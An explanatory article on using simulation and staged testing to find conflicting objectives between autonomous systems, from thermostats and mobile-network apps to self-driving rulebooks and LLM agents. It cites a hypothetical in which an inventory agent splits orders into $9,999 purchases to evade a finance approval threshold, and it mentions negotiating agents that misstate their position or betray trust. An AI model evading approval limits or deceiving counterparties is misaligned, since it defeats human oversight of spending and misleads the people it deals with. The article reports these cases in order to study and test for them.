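# Using simulation and staged testing to find conflicting objectives between autonomous systems before deployment

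## What conflicting objectives between autonomous systems are, and why separate tests miss them

An autonomous system, or agent, is a machine or program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal without needing approval for each step. Examples include self-driving cars, trading programs, software that tunes mobile networks, and office assistants built on language models. When several such systems act in the same environment, one can block another's goal even if each works well alone. Engineers look for these conflicts before release by running the systems together, first in simulation and then in settings closer to real use.

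Two temperature controllers can pass separate tests and still conflict when installed in the same room. Suppose the heater runs whenever the room is below 72°F (about 22°C), and the cooler runs whenever it is above 68°F (20°C). Tested alone, the heater warms a cold room to 72°F and switches off, and the cooler brings a hot room down to 68°F and switches off, so both pass. Installed together, they bring the temperature to between 68°F and 72°F, where neither switches off. The occupants may notice nothing, since 70°F is comfortable, but the conflict raises the energy bill, which neither test measured.

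This fault occurs in real buildings. Some control systems let an operator set the heating target above the cooling target, which makes the equipment heat and cool at once, according to a guide to retuning building controls from PNNL, a US national laboratory. The guide recommends setting the cooling target at least 3°F above the heating target, leaving a dead band in which neither heating nor cooling runs. Neighbouring zones can also heat and cool against each other if their thermostat settings differ too much. PNNL puts the prevalence of that fault at 6% across the buildings of the General Services Administration, which manages property for the US government.

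Air conditioners in data centres can conflict in a more roundabout way, as described in *Make Humidification Adjustments*, a page from ENERGY STAR, the US government's energy-efficiency programme. One unit measures the humidity as too high, so it chills the air to remove moisture, then reheats it to its target temperature. A second unit nearby measures the humidity as too low and adds steam. The steam warms the air, so the second unit has to cool it again, and the first unit starts dehumidifying again. Operators can largely stop the cycle by switching off humidity control in some of the units.

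### The basic terms

An objective is a target, a score to maximise or a rule to keep that an owner builds into a system or gives it as an instruction. An objective conflict occurs when one system's pursuit of its objective blocks another objective. Objectives are compatible if, in theory, at least one state satisfies all of them. A heater set to keep a room at 72°F or above and a cooler set to keep it at 68°F or below have incompatible objectives, because no temperature satisfies both.

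Two controllers can have compatible targets and still work against each other. ACHR News, a trade publication for the heating and cooling industry, describes a room in which the heating and cooling targets are both 72°F. Only that temperature satisfies both controllers, but the valves cannot hold it. The heating coil overshoots, the cooling valve opens and undershoots, and the cycle repeats. A shared state is therefore useful only if it is attainable, meaning that the available actions can produce it under the existing conditions. *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN* (Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues, 2026) turns compatibility into a test for mobile-network software.

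The cycling valves are a mild case of destabilising dynamics. These are patterns over time, such as oscillation, amplification or cascades, that arise from interaction between systems and push the whole away from acceptable operation. To catch them before release, engineers need a testbed, which is any controlled setting where they can run the systems together and observe them. A simulation is a testbed in which a model computes the environment. The background population is the other agents and people, real or imitated, that the tested system interacts with in the testbed. A scenario is one specified set of starting conditions, events and participants.

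### Four sources of conflict

A single owner can give its systems conflicting goals. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, describes a hypothetical retailer with two language-model agents. The inventory agent must keep products available whenever customers order them, and the cash-flow agent must minimise the money tied up in unsold stock. The inventory agent builds up three months of buffer stock, and the cash-flow agent delays purchase orders. The inventory agent then marks every order as critical, the cash-flow agent starts to require the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and the inventory agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their own targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and alternates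 between shortages and surplus stock. Because one firm set both targets, it can rewrite them to resolve the conflict.

When agents belong to rival owners, their goals can conflict without any design error. A buyer's procurement agent seeks a low price and the supplier's agent seeks a high one, and no single party has the authority to change both goals. The damage comes from how the agents bargain. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a later Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes agents that misstate their position to secure a deal, and agents that build up trust and then break it when the stakes are highest. An owner may not have asked for these tactics and may not know about them. Testing is also harder, because neither side can look inside the other's agent and each may have to test against an imitation of it.

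Systems with compatible goals can still conflict over something they share. Reid and colleagues (2026) imagine an organisation that gives a team of agents a daily pool of credits for a software service. No agent gains by holding back, so each draws freely. The credits run out well before the reset and every task stalls, including those of agents that used few credits. Voluntary restraint does little when different owners share a resource, because a restrained agent loses its share to the others, so Reid and colleagues turn to quotas, prices and automatic cut-offs instead.

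Autonomous systems can also conflict through a shared market. In another hypothetical case from 2025, Reid and colleagues describe a retailer whose forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro games consoles. The ordering agent buys enough stock to meet that demand, assuming current prices, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%. The stock arrives just as the higher prices drive customers away. Either decision might have made sense without the other.

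A single system may also have goals that conflict only when it operates alongside others. For example, a delivery vehicle may be instructed to arrive quickly and to keep a safe gap to the car in front. On an empty road it can do both. In heavy traffic other drivers pull into the gap, and the vehicle must either drop back each time and run late or follow more closely. Testing the vehicle alone won't show which it will do, because the choice never comes up. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues describes a similar problem with shared resources, where even an agent with an explicit goal of conserving may strike a different balance than its owner intended, and agents that see others over-extracting may extract more themselves.

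### Direct, indirect and implicit conflict

An engineer also needs to know how one system affects another, which the origin of their goals does not show. Mobile-network engineers have terms for this. In an Open RAN network (RAN stands for radio access network, the part that connects phones to the operator), independent suppliers write control apps that run side by side. xApps adjust the network in near-real time, and rApps set slower-moving policy. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the specifications, sorts conflicts between xApps into three classes.

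In a direct conflict, two apps set the same control. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) gives an example in which one app tunes handovers between cells, another manages capacity and coverage, and both set transmit power. According to slides from the O-RAN Software Community, which develops open-source software for these networks, a conflict manager, the program that screens the apps' requests, can observe such conflicts directly.

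In an indirect conflict, the apps set different controls that have an observable link, and they move a shared performance measure in opposite directions. The heater and the cooler are an example, since they use separate valves but affect the same air temperature.

An implicit conflict has no link that engineers can observe in advance. *ZODIAC* (2026) uses a definition in which each app respects its own limits, but their combination breaks a system-wide constraint that stays hidden until the apps run together.

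*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* describes the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts as hard to understand. A survey, *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (2026), distinguishes them by what engineers know. A conflict is indirect when they know how the parameter affects the performance measure, and implicit when they see the interaction only through degraded service. A conflict can therefore change class without any change in the equipment. The conflict between the data-centre units is implicit for an operator who sees only a high electricity bill, but becomes indirect once the operator learns that steam warms the air. Much of joint testing consists of turning implicit conflicts into indirect ones. The survey treats timing as a condition that changes when a conflict of any class appears, rather than as a separate class.

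These classes describe how the systems are connected but leave open whether their goals can be reconciled. Zolghadr and colleagues consider a throughput app that requests more radio capacity only when speed falls below its acceptable range, and an energy-saving app that requests less only when speed rises above its own. While speed stays within both ranges, neither app changes the control they share. So a direct conflict in the O-RAN sense is a warning sign and may not be a conflict between objectives.

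*Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) adds two categories that concern the goals themselves. In a policy conflict, an app can serve each goal separately but not together in the network's current state. In an objective incompatibility, the goals conflict no matter which apps the operator assigns, so someone has to compromise on a goal.

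### Why individual safety does not compose

Owners usually test a system before they release it, but as Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025, "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". In their 2026 report, they conclude that owners should test all the agents together, in the configuration they will deploy.

*PACIFISTA* (2024), a study of conflicts between apps in Open RAN mobile networks, ran a throughput app and an energy-saving app alone and then together. It found that apps with conflicting goals can make a network severely unstable and degrade its performance by up to 30%. Even apps with similar goals reduced users' throughput by 16%.

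*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, each incapable of reaching any forbidden outcome alone, can reach one when they combine their capabilities. For example, if one agent can read customer records and another can post to a public website, together they can publish the records, though neither could alone. This outcome needs both capabilities at once, which a diagram that only links one capability to another cannot represent. The paper's counterexample is deliberately minimal and shows that composition can fail, not how often it does. By the same logic, an outcome that needs a contribution from each of three agents will not appear in any test of two.

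An agent's choices also depend on earlier messages, changes in its surroundings and how far the task has progressed, so after several rounds it may behave quite differently from how it began. Reid and colleagues conclude in the 2025 report that static tests with single prompts cannot reveal these changes in behaviour. Their inventory agent could pass any solo test for honest ordering, because it had no approval threshold to evade until the cash-flow agent created one.

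The number of combinations to test also grows quickly as systems are added. Twenty systems form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), 1,140 triples (20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6) and more than a million groups of two or more. If each system has three modes, every triple has 27 combinations of modes, so the triples alone produce 30,780 cases. Many agents also act partly at random, so one run per case proves little. Zolghadr and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each configuration of just two apps. Running 100 for each of the triples' cases would take about three million runs. *Multi-Agent System Testing*, a guide from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, calls comprehensive testing infeasible beyond small numbers of agents.

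Checking objectives in pairs can answer one narrow question, whether they are compatible on paper. Zolghadr and colleagues prove that when every objective is an acceptable range on some measure, a set of any size is compatible if every pair in it is. The proof does not show what the systems will do over time.

Testing each system separately is still useful, because more reliable parts pass on fewer errors. Reid and colleagues (2026) cite a study of a chain of agents in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* warns that several apps can run together without the conflict between them ever appearing. Engineers running a joint test therefore have to look for the conditions that bring it out.

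### The order of testing

It makes sense to look for conflicts first where a failure does no harm. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues sets out four stages, from simulation to full deployment, and an analysis on paper can come before all four.

1. Paper analysis: write down each system's objectives and controls, and look for contradictions.
2. Simulation: run the agents together in simplified scenarios for early clues about how they interact.
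3. Sandbox: test under realistic constraints in an isolated environment, where actions have no effect outside.
4. Pilot: deploy in the real setting at limited scale, with extra supervision.
5. Full deployment: monitor for known failures and keep a channel open for unknown ones.

Each stage also checks the one before it. If the sandbox results contradict the simulation results, the team should find out why before exposing customers to any of the systems.

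## Writing objectives down so that a conflict can be checked

A railway may aim to carry more passengers and to run its trains safely. These aims can conflict, because carrying more passengers means running trains closer together. But nobody can check whether they do until someone specifies the minimum safe distance between trains.

Requirements engineering, the work of deciding what a software system should do, includes a method for turning such aims into statements an engineer can check. The analyst searches the planning documents for words such as "objective", "purpose" and "in order to", then asks the reason for each aim and how the system could achieve it. *Building Formal Requirements Models for Reliable Software* (van Lamsweerde, 2001) applies this method to a planning document for BART, the rail network of the San Francisco Bay Area. Part of the aim of "safe transportation" became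 a rule that a train must stay far enough behind the one in front to stop in time if that train halts suddenly. An engineer can check this by comparing the gap between the trains with the stopping distance of the one behind.

Some aims, such as "serve more passengers", have no clear-cut point at which a system has met them. Van Lamsweerde calls these soft goals in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*. They help in choosing between two designs, but no test can show whether a system has met them. The same paper distinguishes requirements, which the new software must meet itself, from assumptions, which depend on something else in its surroundings. When several autonomous systems share a road or a network, one team's assumption is often about another team's system, so it helps to check whether the other team has written it down as a requirement.

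For a controller that makes continual adjustments, a checkable objective has three parts: a measured quantity, a target and a tolerance. In their mobile-network study, Zolghadr and colleagues write both apps' objectives in this form. "Give users good speeds" becomes a range for the cell's total download throughput, in megabits per second (Mbps). "Save energy" becomes a range for the same quantity, because the energy-saving app in this model cannot measure energy and uses only throughput.

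An objective's tolerance matters as much as its target. An app instructed to maximise throughput can never stop requesting resources, so it will eventually conflict with any app designed to save them. Replacing "maximise" with an acceptable range may remove the conflict before anyone builds a testbed.

### When two targets fit together

Suppose the throughput app has a target of 33 Mbps and the energy-saving app a target of 23 Mbps, each with a tolerance of 10 Mbps. The acceptable range is then 23 to 43 Mbps for the throughput app and 13 to 33 Mbps for the energy-saving app. Any value from 23 to 33 Mbps satisfies both targets within tolerance.

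The general condition follows from the same comparison. Call the higher target r₁ and the lower one r₂, with tolerances δ₁ and δ₂. The two ranges overlap if the bottom of the higher range is no higher than the top of the lower range:

r₁ − δ₁ ≤ r₂ + δ₂

Rearranged, this becomes:

r₁ − r₂ ≤ δ₁ + δ₂

Two agents are compatible when the gap between their targets is at most the sum of their tolerances. In the example, the gap is 10 Mbps and the tolerances add up to 20 Mbps, which leaves a shared range 10 Mbps wide. At a gap of 20 Mbps the range shrinks to a single value, and at any larger gap it disappears.

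With more than two agents, all of them can be satisfied as long as the highest lower limit is no higher than the lowest upper limit. Those two limits belong either to one agent, whose own range is never empty, or to two agents, whose pairwise check already compares them. So if every pair passes, the whole group passes. Adding an agent to a group of twenty takes only twenty more comparisons on each measure they all share. A failed comparison also identifies the two agents whose owners need to talk.

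This shortcut is the one-dimensional case of Helly's theorem, a result about overlapping shapes, and it depends on each agent judging each measure separately. Suppose one app limits cell A to 4 units of power, a second limits cell B to 4, and a third needs the two cells to use at least 10 in total. Any two of these goals can be met together (for example, 4 units in cell A and 6 in cell B satisfy the first and third apps), but all three cannot, because the two limits allow a total of only 8. Zolghadr and colleagues leave goals that link several measures to future work, so an engineer with such goals needs to check the whole group at once.

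### Compatible on paper, out of reach in the network

The inequality doesn't describe the network, so to see what was possible on the network, Zolghadr and colleagues simulated one cell in ns-3, a widely used network simulator, with ten stationary phones that each requested 4.5 Mbps. Both apps could change the number of resource blocks, the slices of radio capacity that a base station shares out among phones. Each app could choose 6, 15, 25, 50, 75 or 100 blocks every 100 milliseconds.

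Each app had a tolerance of 10 Mbps. The researchers placed the two targets symmetrically around 28 Mbps, a throughput the cell could achieve, and moved them further apart in each successive setting. They ran each setting 100 times and took the median. They measured violation as how far throughput fell outside an app's range, as a percentage of the limit it crossed, averaged over time and over the two apps. The network let the apps share control if they were compatible and otherwise gave the energy-saving app priority.

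| Gap between targets | Range that both apps accept | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 Mbps | At least 3 Mbps wide | Below 0.2% |
| Between 18 and 20 Mbps | Less than 2 Mbps wide | Rises to about 5.8% |
| 25 Mbps | None (the ranges are 5 Mbps apart) | About 26% |

Analysis on paper would miss the problem in the middle row. At a gap of 19 Mbps, both apps accept anything from 27.5 to 28.5 Mbps, so they are compatible, but none of the six allocations produced a throughput in that range. Subtracting one target from the other was enough to find the incompatibility above 20 Mbps, but finding the unattainable range just below that took a model of the cell. Incompatible apps need a change of goal, while finer steps between allocations might be enough for the apps in the middle row.

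Whether a target can be met may also depend on the time of day. In a second experiment, the apps had targets 7 Mbps apart and tolerances of 11 Mbps, so any rate from 37 to 52 Mbps satisfied both. The researchers then varied the number of phones from 10 to 150, each requesting 1 Mbps. With 30 phones or fewer, users requested at most 30 Mbps, so the cell could not deliver 37 Mbps whichever app was in control, and violation was high under every policy. The wording of the objective is partly at fault. A target of "37 Mbps, or everything users request if that is less" would make sense in quiet hours too.

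With 50 phones, the cell could reach the shared range, and the choice of policy began to matter. Violation was about 0.2% when the apps shared control and about 4% when one had priority. Many existing conflict managers arbitrate whenever two apps set the same control. In this experiment, arbitrating between compatible apps blocked one of them for no benefit and produced most of the violation. The result supports arbitrating only when goals are incompatible, at least for two apps and one measure in a single cell with steady traffic. In a real network, phone movement and interference from neighbouring cells would also change which throughputs the cell can reach.

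### Rules that agree until something happens

Many objectives are rules, and two rules can be compatible for years before some event brings them into conflict. Requirements engineers call such goals divergent and the circumstance that triggers the conflict a boundary condition. *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) presents ways to find these conditions and resolve the conflicts.

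The BART document, for example, has two rules about the speed that the control system commands when a train is not under orders to slow down. For safety, the commanded speed may exceed the train's actual speed by no more than a margin that depends on the distance to the next obstacle. For a smooth ride, the commanded speed must exceed the actual speed by more than 7 mph (about 11 km/h). If a train is travelling at 30 mph and the safety margin is 12 mph, any command above 37 and up to 42 mph satisfies both rules. If the margin is only 5 mph, the command must be above 37 and no more than 35 mph, which is impossible. The boundary condition is therefore a safety margin of 7 mph or less. This is the same overlap test as before, except that one of the limits changes as the train approaches the obstacle. Van Lamsweerde's fix is to keep the safety rule and suspend the comfort rule whenever the margin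 is 7 mph or less.

Other rules have no numbers to compare, and for these the definition has to be stricter. Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *ACoRe*, use the example of a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. One rule requires the pump to be on at the next time step whenever the water is high. The other requires it to be off at the next step whenever a sensor detects methane, because switching it on could cause an explosion. The proposed boundary condition is that at some moment the water is high and methane is present. It has to pass three tests:

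1. The goals cannot all hold if the condition occurs. At the next step the water rule needs the pump on and the methane rule needs it off, so one of them must fail.
2. Removing any one goal removes the conflict. Without the methane rule the pump can simply run, and without the water rule it can stay off. This test keeps goals that play no part out of the diagnosis.
3. The condition is more than a restatement that the goals fail. High water and methane are facts about the mine, which an engineer can look for or create in a test.

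The rules are consistent as long as high water and methane never occur together. In the textbook version one controller follows both rules, but the reasoning would be the same if one company supplied a drainage unit and another a gas-safety unit. Each company would test only its own unit, the first with high water and the second with methane, and both units would pass. From the boundary condition, the team knows to run the two units together with high water and methane both present. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) presents a way to find such conditions automatically from the written rules.

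Two obvious repairs would make the rules consistent. The pump could run at high water only if there is no methane, which leaves a risk of flooding, or it could stop for methane only if the water is not high, which leaves a risk of explosion. ACoRe, a program that searches for repairs, can generate either one. Carvalho and colleagues tried it on 25 sets of requirements and it found repairs for all of them, although its best search methods reproduced only 3 of the 8 repairs that people had written by hand. The program favours repairs that stay close to the original rules. Closeness is a reasonable guide to what the engineer meant, but someone who knows the mine still has to decide which risk to accept.

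### Ranking rules that cannot all hold

Writing an exception for every boundary condition becomes laborious when there are dozens of rules, as there are for a self-driving car. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the approach that nuTonomy used for its cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher-ranked rule.

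Suppose a car travelling too fast to stop meets an obstacle, and the only way round it crosses a double white line. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying behind the line, the car crosses, because no amount of good lane-keeping can make up for a collision. A weighted sum, which many driving benchmarks use, doesn't guarantee this unless someone chooses the weights carefully.

The scores matter because the rulebook has to guide the car even when the car must break a rule. A speed limit that scores 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it gives a speeding car no reason to slow down unless it can get back under the limit. Censi and colleagues instead suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard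 as it can.

Small differences in how an objective is scored can change which outcome ranks first. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) writes 19 driving objectives as formulas and considers two ways to score a car that gets too close to other vehicles. One takes the worst single shortfall in clearance and the other adds up all the shortfalls. Suppose one route is too close by 1 metre at a single moment, and another by 0.3 metres at five moments. Taking the worst shortfall favours the second route (0.3 against 1), while adding them up favours the first (1 against 1.5). Two manufacturers could therefore both claim to rank clearance highly and still build cars that choose differently in the same traffic.

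The order of the rules can be just as contentious. In another example from Censi and colleagues, the only way round an obstacle leads into an oncoming vehicle. If the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, the car hits the obstacle in its own lane. When the researchers gave both kinds of collision the same rank, their planner chose a different path. They argue that the priorities should ideally come from national regulation after public debate, since the people in the other vehicle also have a stake in them.

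A rulebook can also leave some priorities open. If it does not rank staying in the lane against keeping clear of obstacles, one developer's car can squeeze past a parked van within its lane while another's crosses the lane boundary to leave more room, and both comply with the rulebook. Censi and colleagues count this freedom as an advantage, which it is for a single car. But when cars from both developers share a street, neither can rely on the rulebook to predict what the other will do, so the open priorities are a good source of test cases.

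### Finding conflicts over values

Even a complete ranking of objectives for each car may not determine what happens when two cars meet. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, describe two vehicles that reach a narrowing road at the same time. Each has the goals of going ahead and avoiding a collision, but they cannot both achieve these goals unless they agree on who yields.

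The paper also treats conflicts that one party does not know about. A car may overtake cyclists at a legal distance and detect no conflict, even though there is an actual one because the cyclists feel intimidated. A car may also believe it faces a conflict when a solution that suits everyone is available. Better sensors or an exchange of information may be enough to resolve this second kind of conflict.

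To find such cases before release, developers start with rough assumptions about what people value and build a simple model of a typical encounter, including each party's goals, beliefs and possible actions. They use simulation, or a systematic search of the states the model can reach, to generate conflict scenarios. They show these scenarios to the people concerned, correct the model and repeat. In the cycling example, changing the lighting and road surface might prompt cyclists to mention splashed water or noise, which the first model left out. Developers can then start to define "comfort" in measurable terms, such as passing distance on a wet road.

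The developers can respond by teaching the car to recognise signs of discomfort, by forbidding close overtaking or by relaxing its travel-time goal. Whichever they choose, the scenario becomes a test case for the next version. Rakow and colleagues also use tolerances to decide when the car should stop settling conflicts alone. In their example, a driver accepts a journey up to 20% longer than planned, and within that limit the car may trade travel time against emissions and smooth traffic flow. If it predicts with 85% confidence that it will exceed the limit, it asks the driver. The paper gives examples but does not report a trial, so it is not yet known how many real conflicts the method would catch.

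### Scoring a whole population

Interviews and scenarios work for a few kinds of encounter, but a market or a city may contain thousands of agents with different goals, and a developer may first want to know where conflict is most likely. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for this. In its simplest form, the score is the probability that two agents picked at random hold incompatible goals in a given area, such as grocery shopping. If a large population is split evenly among k mutually exclusive goals, the score approaches (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 for two goals.

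The fuller version allows for partial conflict and for the weight each agent gives the issue. A pair's score is its degree of conflict, from 0 to 1, multiplied by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights, and the population's score is the average over all pairs. The paper's example is a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. For groceries, all three have roughly the same objective, and the population's score is 0.09. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, while the recommendation system's objective is to raise the value of each order. That pair has a conflict of 0.9 and weights of 0.6 and 1, so its score is 0.9 × √0.6, or about 0.70. The average of this score and those of the two milder pairs is 0.42.

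The researchers judged the inputs in this example by hand, so the score summarises an analyst's view of the conflict rather than detecting it. Averaging across areas can also hide the most serious conflict. In a second example, a vehicle and a pedestrian may differ over how to avoid eight kinds of traffic incident. If they conflict completely on all eight, the paper's weights give the pair a score of 0.70 for pedestrian collisions but only 0.21 on average, because the pedestrian cares little about matters such as stop signs. A developer using the score to choose what to test should look at each area separately.

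### Agents with no written objective

One objection is that learned agents have no written objective to check. A driving program trained on human examples contains no line specifying how much clearance to keep, and a language model contains no written target or tolerance for the orders it places. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that how to learn an agent's goals is still an open question.

The people responsible for a learned agent can still write down its instructions, although these rarely cover every case. The retailer's inventory agent, for example, had no instruction about splitting orders. If the developers train the agent by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, they can also write down the reward. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a driving planner of this kind a ranked set of traffic rules, with a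 ban on overtaking second and a rule that mainly affects traffic efficiency last. But the reward describes what training encouraged, and the agent may have learned something slightly different.

It is most useful to specify acceptable outcomes, because doing so requires no knowledge of how the agent works. Censi and colleagues deliberately wrote the rules in their rulebook to score only what an observer could see happen in the world, not the car's internal state. Developers can learn some of the scores from data, as long as the safety rules keep the highest priority.

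Once owners have written down acceptable outcomes, the compatibility check still applies to learned agents. If two owners' acceptable ranges do not overlap, no pair of agents can satisfy both owners, however the agents were trained. If the ranges do overlap, the result is less reassuring than in the network model, where each app leaves the control alone while throughput is inside its range. A learned agent may have learned to request more capacity even when its owner would be satisfied.

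An engineer has to observe the agent to learn what it does in practice. The engineer can vary the throughput in a testbed, record where the agent starts to intervene, and repeat the compatibility check with those limits in place of the written ones. Statistical profiling of network controllers extends this idea to many controls and measures. But the same record can fit more than one goal. A car that has never passed a cyclist closer than 1.5 metres may be keeping its distance, or it may never have met a cyclist on a narrow street. The engineer has to test the car with a cyclist on a narrow street to find out which explanation is right.

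## Building the testbed

A testbed's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the features of reality that matter to the question being tested, so a plain testbed can have higher fidelity than a detailed one, depending on the question. For example, a test of how much room a self-driving car gives a cyclist on a narrow street has to reproduce the street's width, but it can ignore the colour of the houses unless the car's cameras are part of the test.

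In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues divide a simulation of several agents into the environment, the agents, the infrastructure that connects them and the controls that restrain them. A team also needs good logs to find out why a run failed.

### What each part has to reproduce

The environment is whatever the agents observe and change. It has to include every way one agent's actions could affect another. For the retailer's inventory and cash-flow agents, that means stock that can run out, deliveries that take time and a limited amount of cash. If cash were unlimited, the two agents' objectives would rarely conflict. The team can leave out the warehouse's floor plan and most of the product range.

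If the agents depend on a software service that the team cannot use in a test, a language model can sometimes stand in for it. In *MIRAGE* (2026), the model answers each request and keeps track of what earlier requests changed. The team doesn't have to write a simulator, but the model may get one of the service's rules wrong. Ordinary code is safer for anything the test result depends on, such as whether an agent can spend the same money twice.

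The agents need to match their deployed versions more closely than any other part of the testbed. A language-model agent's actions depend on its prompt, tools and memory as well as on the model, so the team should set up all of these exactly as it will release them. Reid and colleagues warn that small changes to an agent can alter how the whole group behaves, and that new wording or a new tool in effect makes it a different agent. If the inventory agent can place only one order a day in the test, it cannot split a large order into small ones, and the test will miss the conflict over the approval threshold. If the team clears the agent's memory after every round or keeps the runs very short, the agent cannot notice that its orders keep arriving late, and so will not start marking them all as critical.

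Reid and colleagues also suggest rewording the prompts without changing their meaning. If the outcome changes a great deal, the team knows not to rely on a result from any one wording. For a conventional controller, the team copies its thresholds and how often it acts.

The testbed has to match the delays, losses and order of events in the channels between agents, such as messages, shared databases and radio links, as well as which agents can read what. Suppose two ordering agents read a stock record that updates once a minute in deployment. Both can see the same shortage and order enough to fill it. If the record updates instantly in the testbed, the second agent sees the first one's order and does nothing, so the test misses the conflict. Message formats can be simpler than the real ones as long as no agent has to interpret them, because an agent that handles tidy inputs may still have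 trouble with messy ones.

The test should include safeguards because agents respond to them, as the inventory agent did to the approval threshold. If a person will approve large orders, the simulated approver should take as long as a real one and sometimes be away. Rerunning the scenario with the safeguard off shows how much depends on it.

The logs should record the state of the environment, every action, every message and its recipients, and whatever the agents store as memory or plans. All entries should be timestamped from one clock so the team can see which agent acted first. An agent's written reasoning is worth keeping, but it may not reflect how the model reached its decision, so the team should compare it with what the agent did. A language model can search long logs for misunderstandings if the team first checks its judgements against those of human readers.

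### Comparing the types of testbed

An emulator runs the real software or protocols under imitated conditions. A digital twin simulates a particular real system and takes in data from it. Hardware in the loop means connecting real equipment, such as a radio or a brake controller, to simulated surroundings.

| Type | What it can reveal | Main costs and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model | Contradictory targets and some tendencies to oscillate | Very cheap, but omits whatever nobody wrote into it |
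| Software simulator | Unattainable targets, and the effects of load and timing | Cheap to repeat once built, but may use simplified copies of the agents |
| Emulator | Faults and delays in the real software | Needs more equipment and often runs no faster than real time |
| Digital twin | Conflicts that depend on one site's layout or traffic | Needs data from the site and regular checks against it |
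| Hardware in the loop | Limits of real radios, sensors or controllers | Equipment is expensive and few runs can go on at once |
| Scaled physical track | Noisy sensing, late commands and imperfect steering among several vehicles | Needs space and staff, and small vehicles move differently from large ones |

The best type of testbed to start with is usually the cheapest one that contains the suspected cause of a conflict. A software simulator met that test for the throughput range that the mobile-network cell could not reach. An emulator could then show whether the real apps send their requests on time.

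One facility can be several of these types at once. Colosseum, at Northeastern University in the US, is a wireless emulator that runs real protocol software over real radios, while other hardware imitates the radio conditions between them. *Driving Innovation in 6G Wireless Technologies* (2024) reports that this other hardware includes 128 radios and 64 programmable chips, which suggests how expensive such a facility is. For *Colosseum as a Digital Twin* (2023), researchers copied a real indoor radio testbed into Colosseum and ran cellular and jamming experiments on both. Throughput in the two had an average similarity of 0.987. This is good evidence that the copy of that room is accurate, but a copy of a city street would need its own comparison.

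Vehicles can be tested on a small track after simulation and before full-scale trials, which are expensive and hard to repeat. Mokhtarian, Xu and colleagues (2024) compare 23 such facilities for vehicles and robot swarms in *A Survey on Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. A driving simulator can include only the sensor errors and delays that someone has modelled. Tests with small vehicles also reveal effects that arise when real hardware and software run together, as Xu, Betz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles and Robot Swarms*.

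Scaling up from model cars to full-size ones causes problems because the same steering command moves them differently, and a radio link across a laboratory may suffer less congestion than one in a city. Traffic that mixes human-driven and autonomous cars is also hard to reproduce. One laboratory partly addresses this by having a person drive a model car using a steering wheel and the view from a camera inside the car.

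### Bots on Meta's own platform

Meta, then called Facebook, simulated users on its real platform, an unusual approach that Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020) call web-enabled simulation in *WES*. In the company's system, WW, bots control test accounts and act through the same hundreds of millions of lines of back-end code that serve real users.

A script creates the bots and their surroundings. The program then advances a virtual clock, carries out the next bot's action, records the result and repeats until it reaches a set objective, such as a number of steps. A layer between the bots and the platform, called the mechanism, controls what each bot can see and do. Engineers can test a new restriction by changing this layer, without rewriting the platform.

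In one application, a scammer bot learns by trial and error to find suitable victims, while the potential victims follow fixed rules. The engineers search for restrictions that hinder the scammer but have little effect on ordinary users. These aims can conflict. For example, a restriction that blocked all messages would stop every scam, but it would fail because it would also stop ordinary users from communicating. A related difficulty is that the correct result for one user may contradict the correct result for another (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025, *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*).

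Ahlgren and colleagues found that as many as 25% of the company's most damaging faults arose from interaction between users, which a test with one account could miss. They also note that a simulation using real code can run only as fast as the platform, and that speeding up the bots may cause timing errors unrelated to normal use. Their bots bypassed the screens and web requests that people use, so the simulation would not have revealed a confusing button.

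Meta later had its simulated users build up posts, friends and messages before the tests began. *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across five apps, tests with these accounts found an average of 115% more faults than tests with empty accounts. The accounts became less useful with repeated use. Once a test had opened all the new messages, for example, there were no notifications left to test, so Meta retired accounts after a set number of uses. Engineers testing agents with memory also have to choose what history the agents start with. A separate simulated world for manual testing had 82,177 test users, and more than 21,000 employees had claimed an account in it.

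### Concordia's game master

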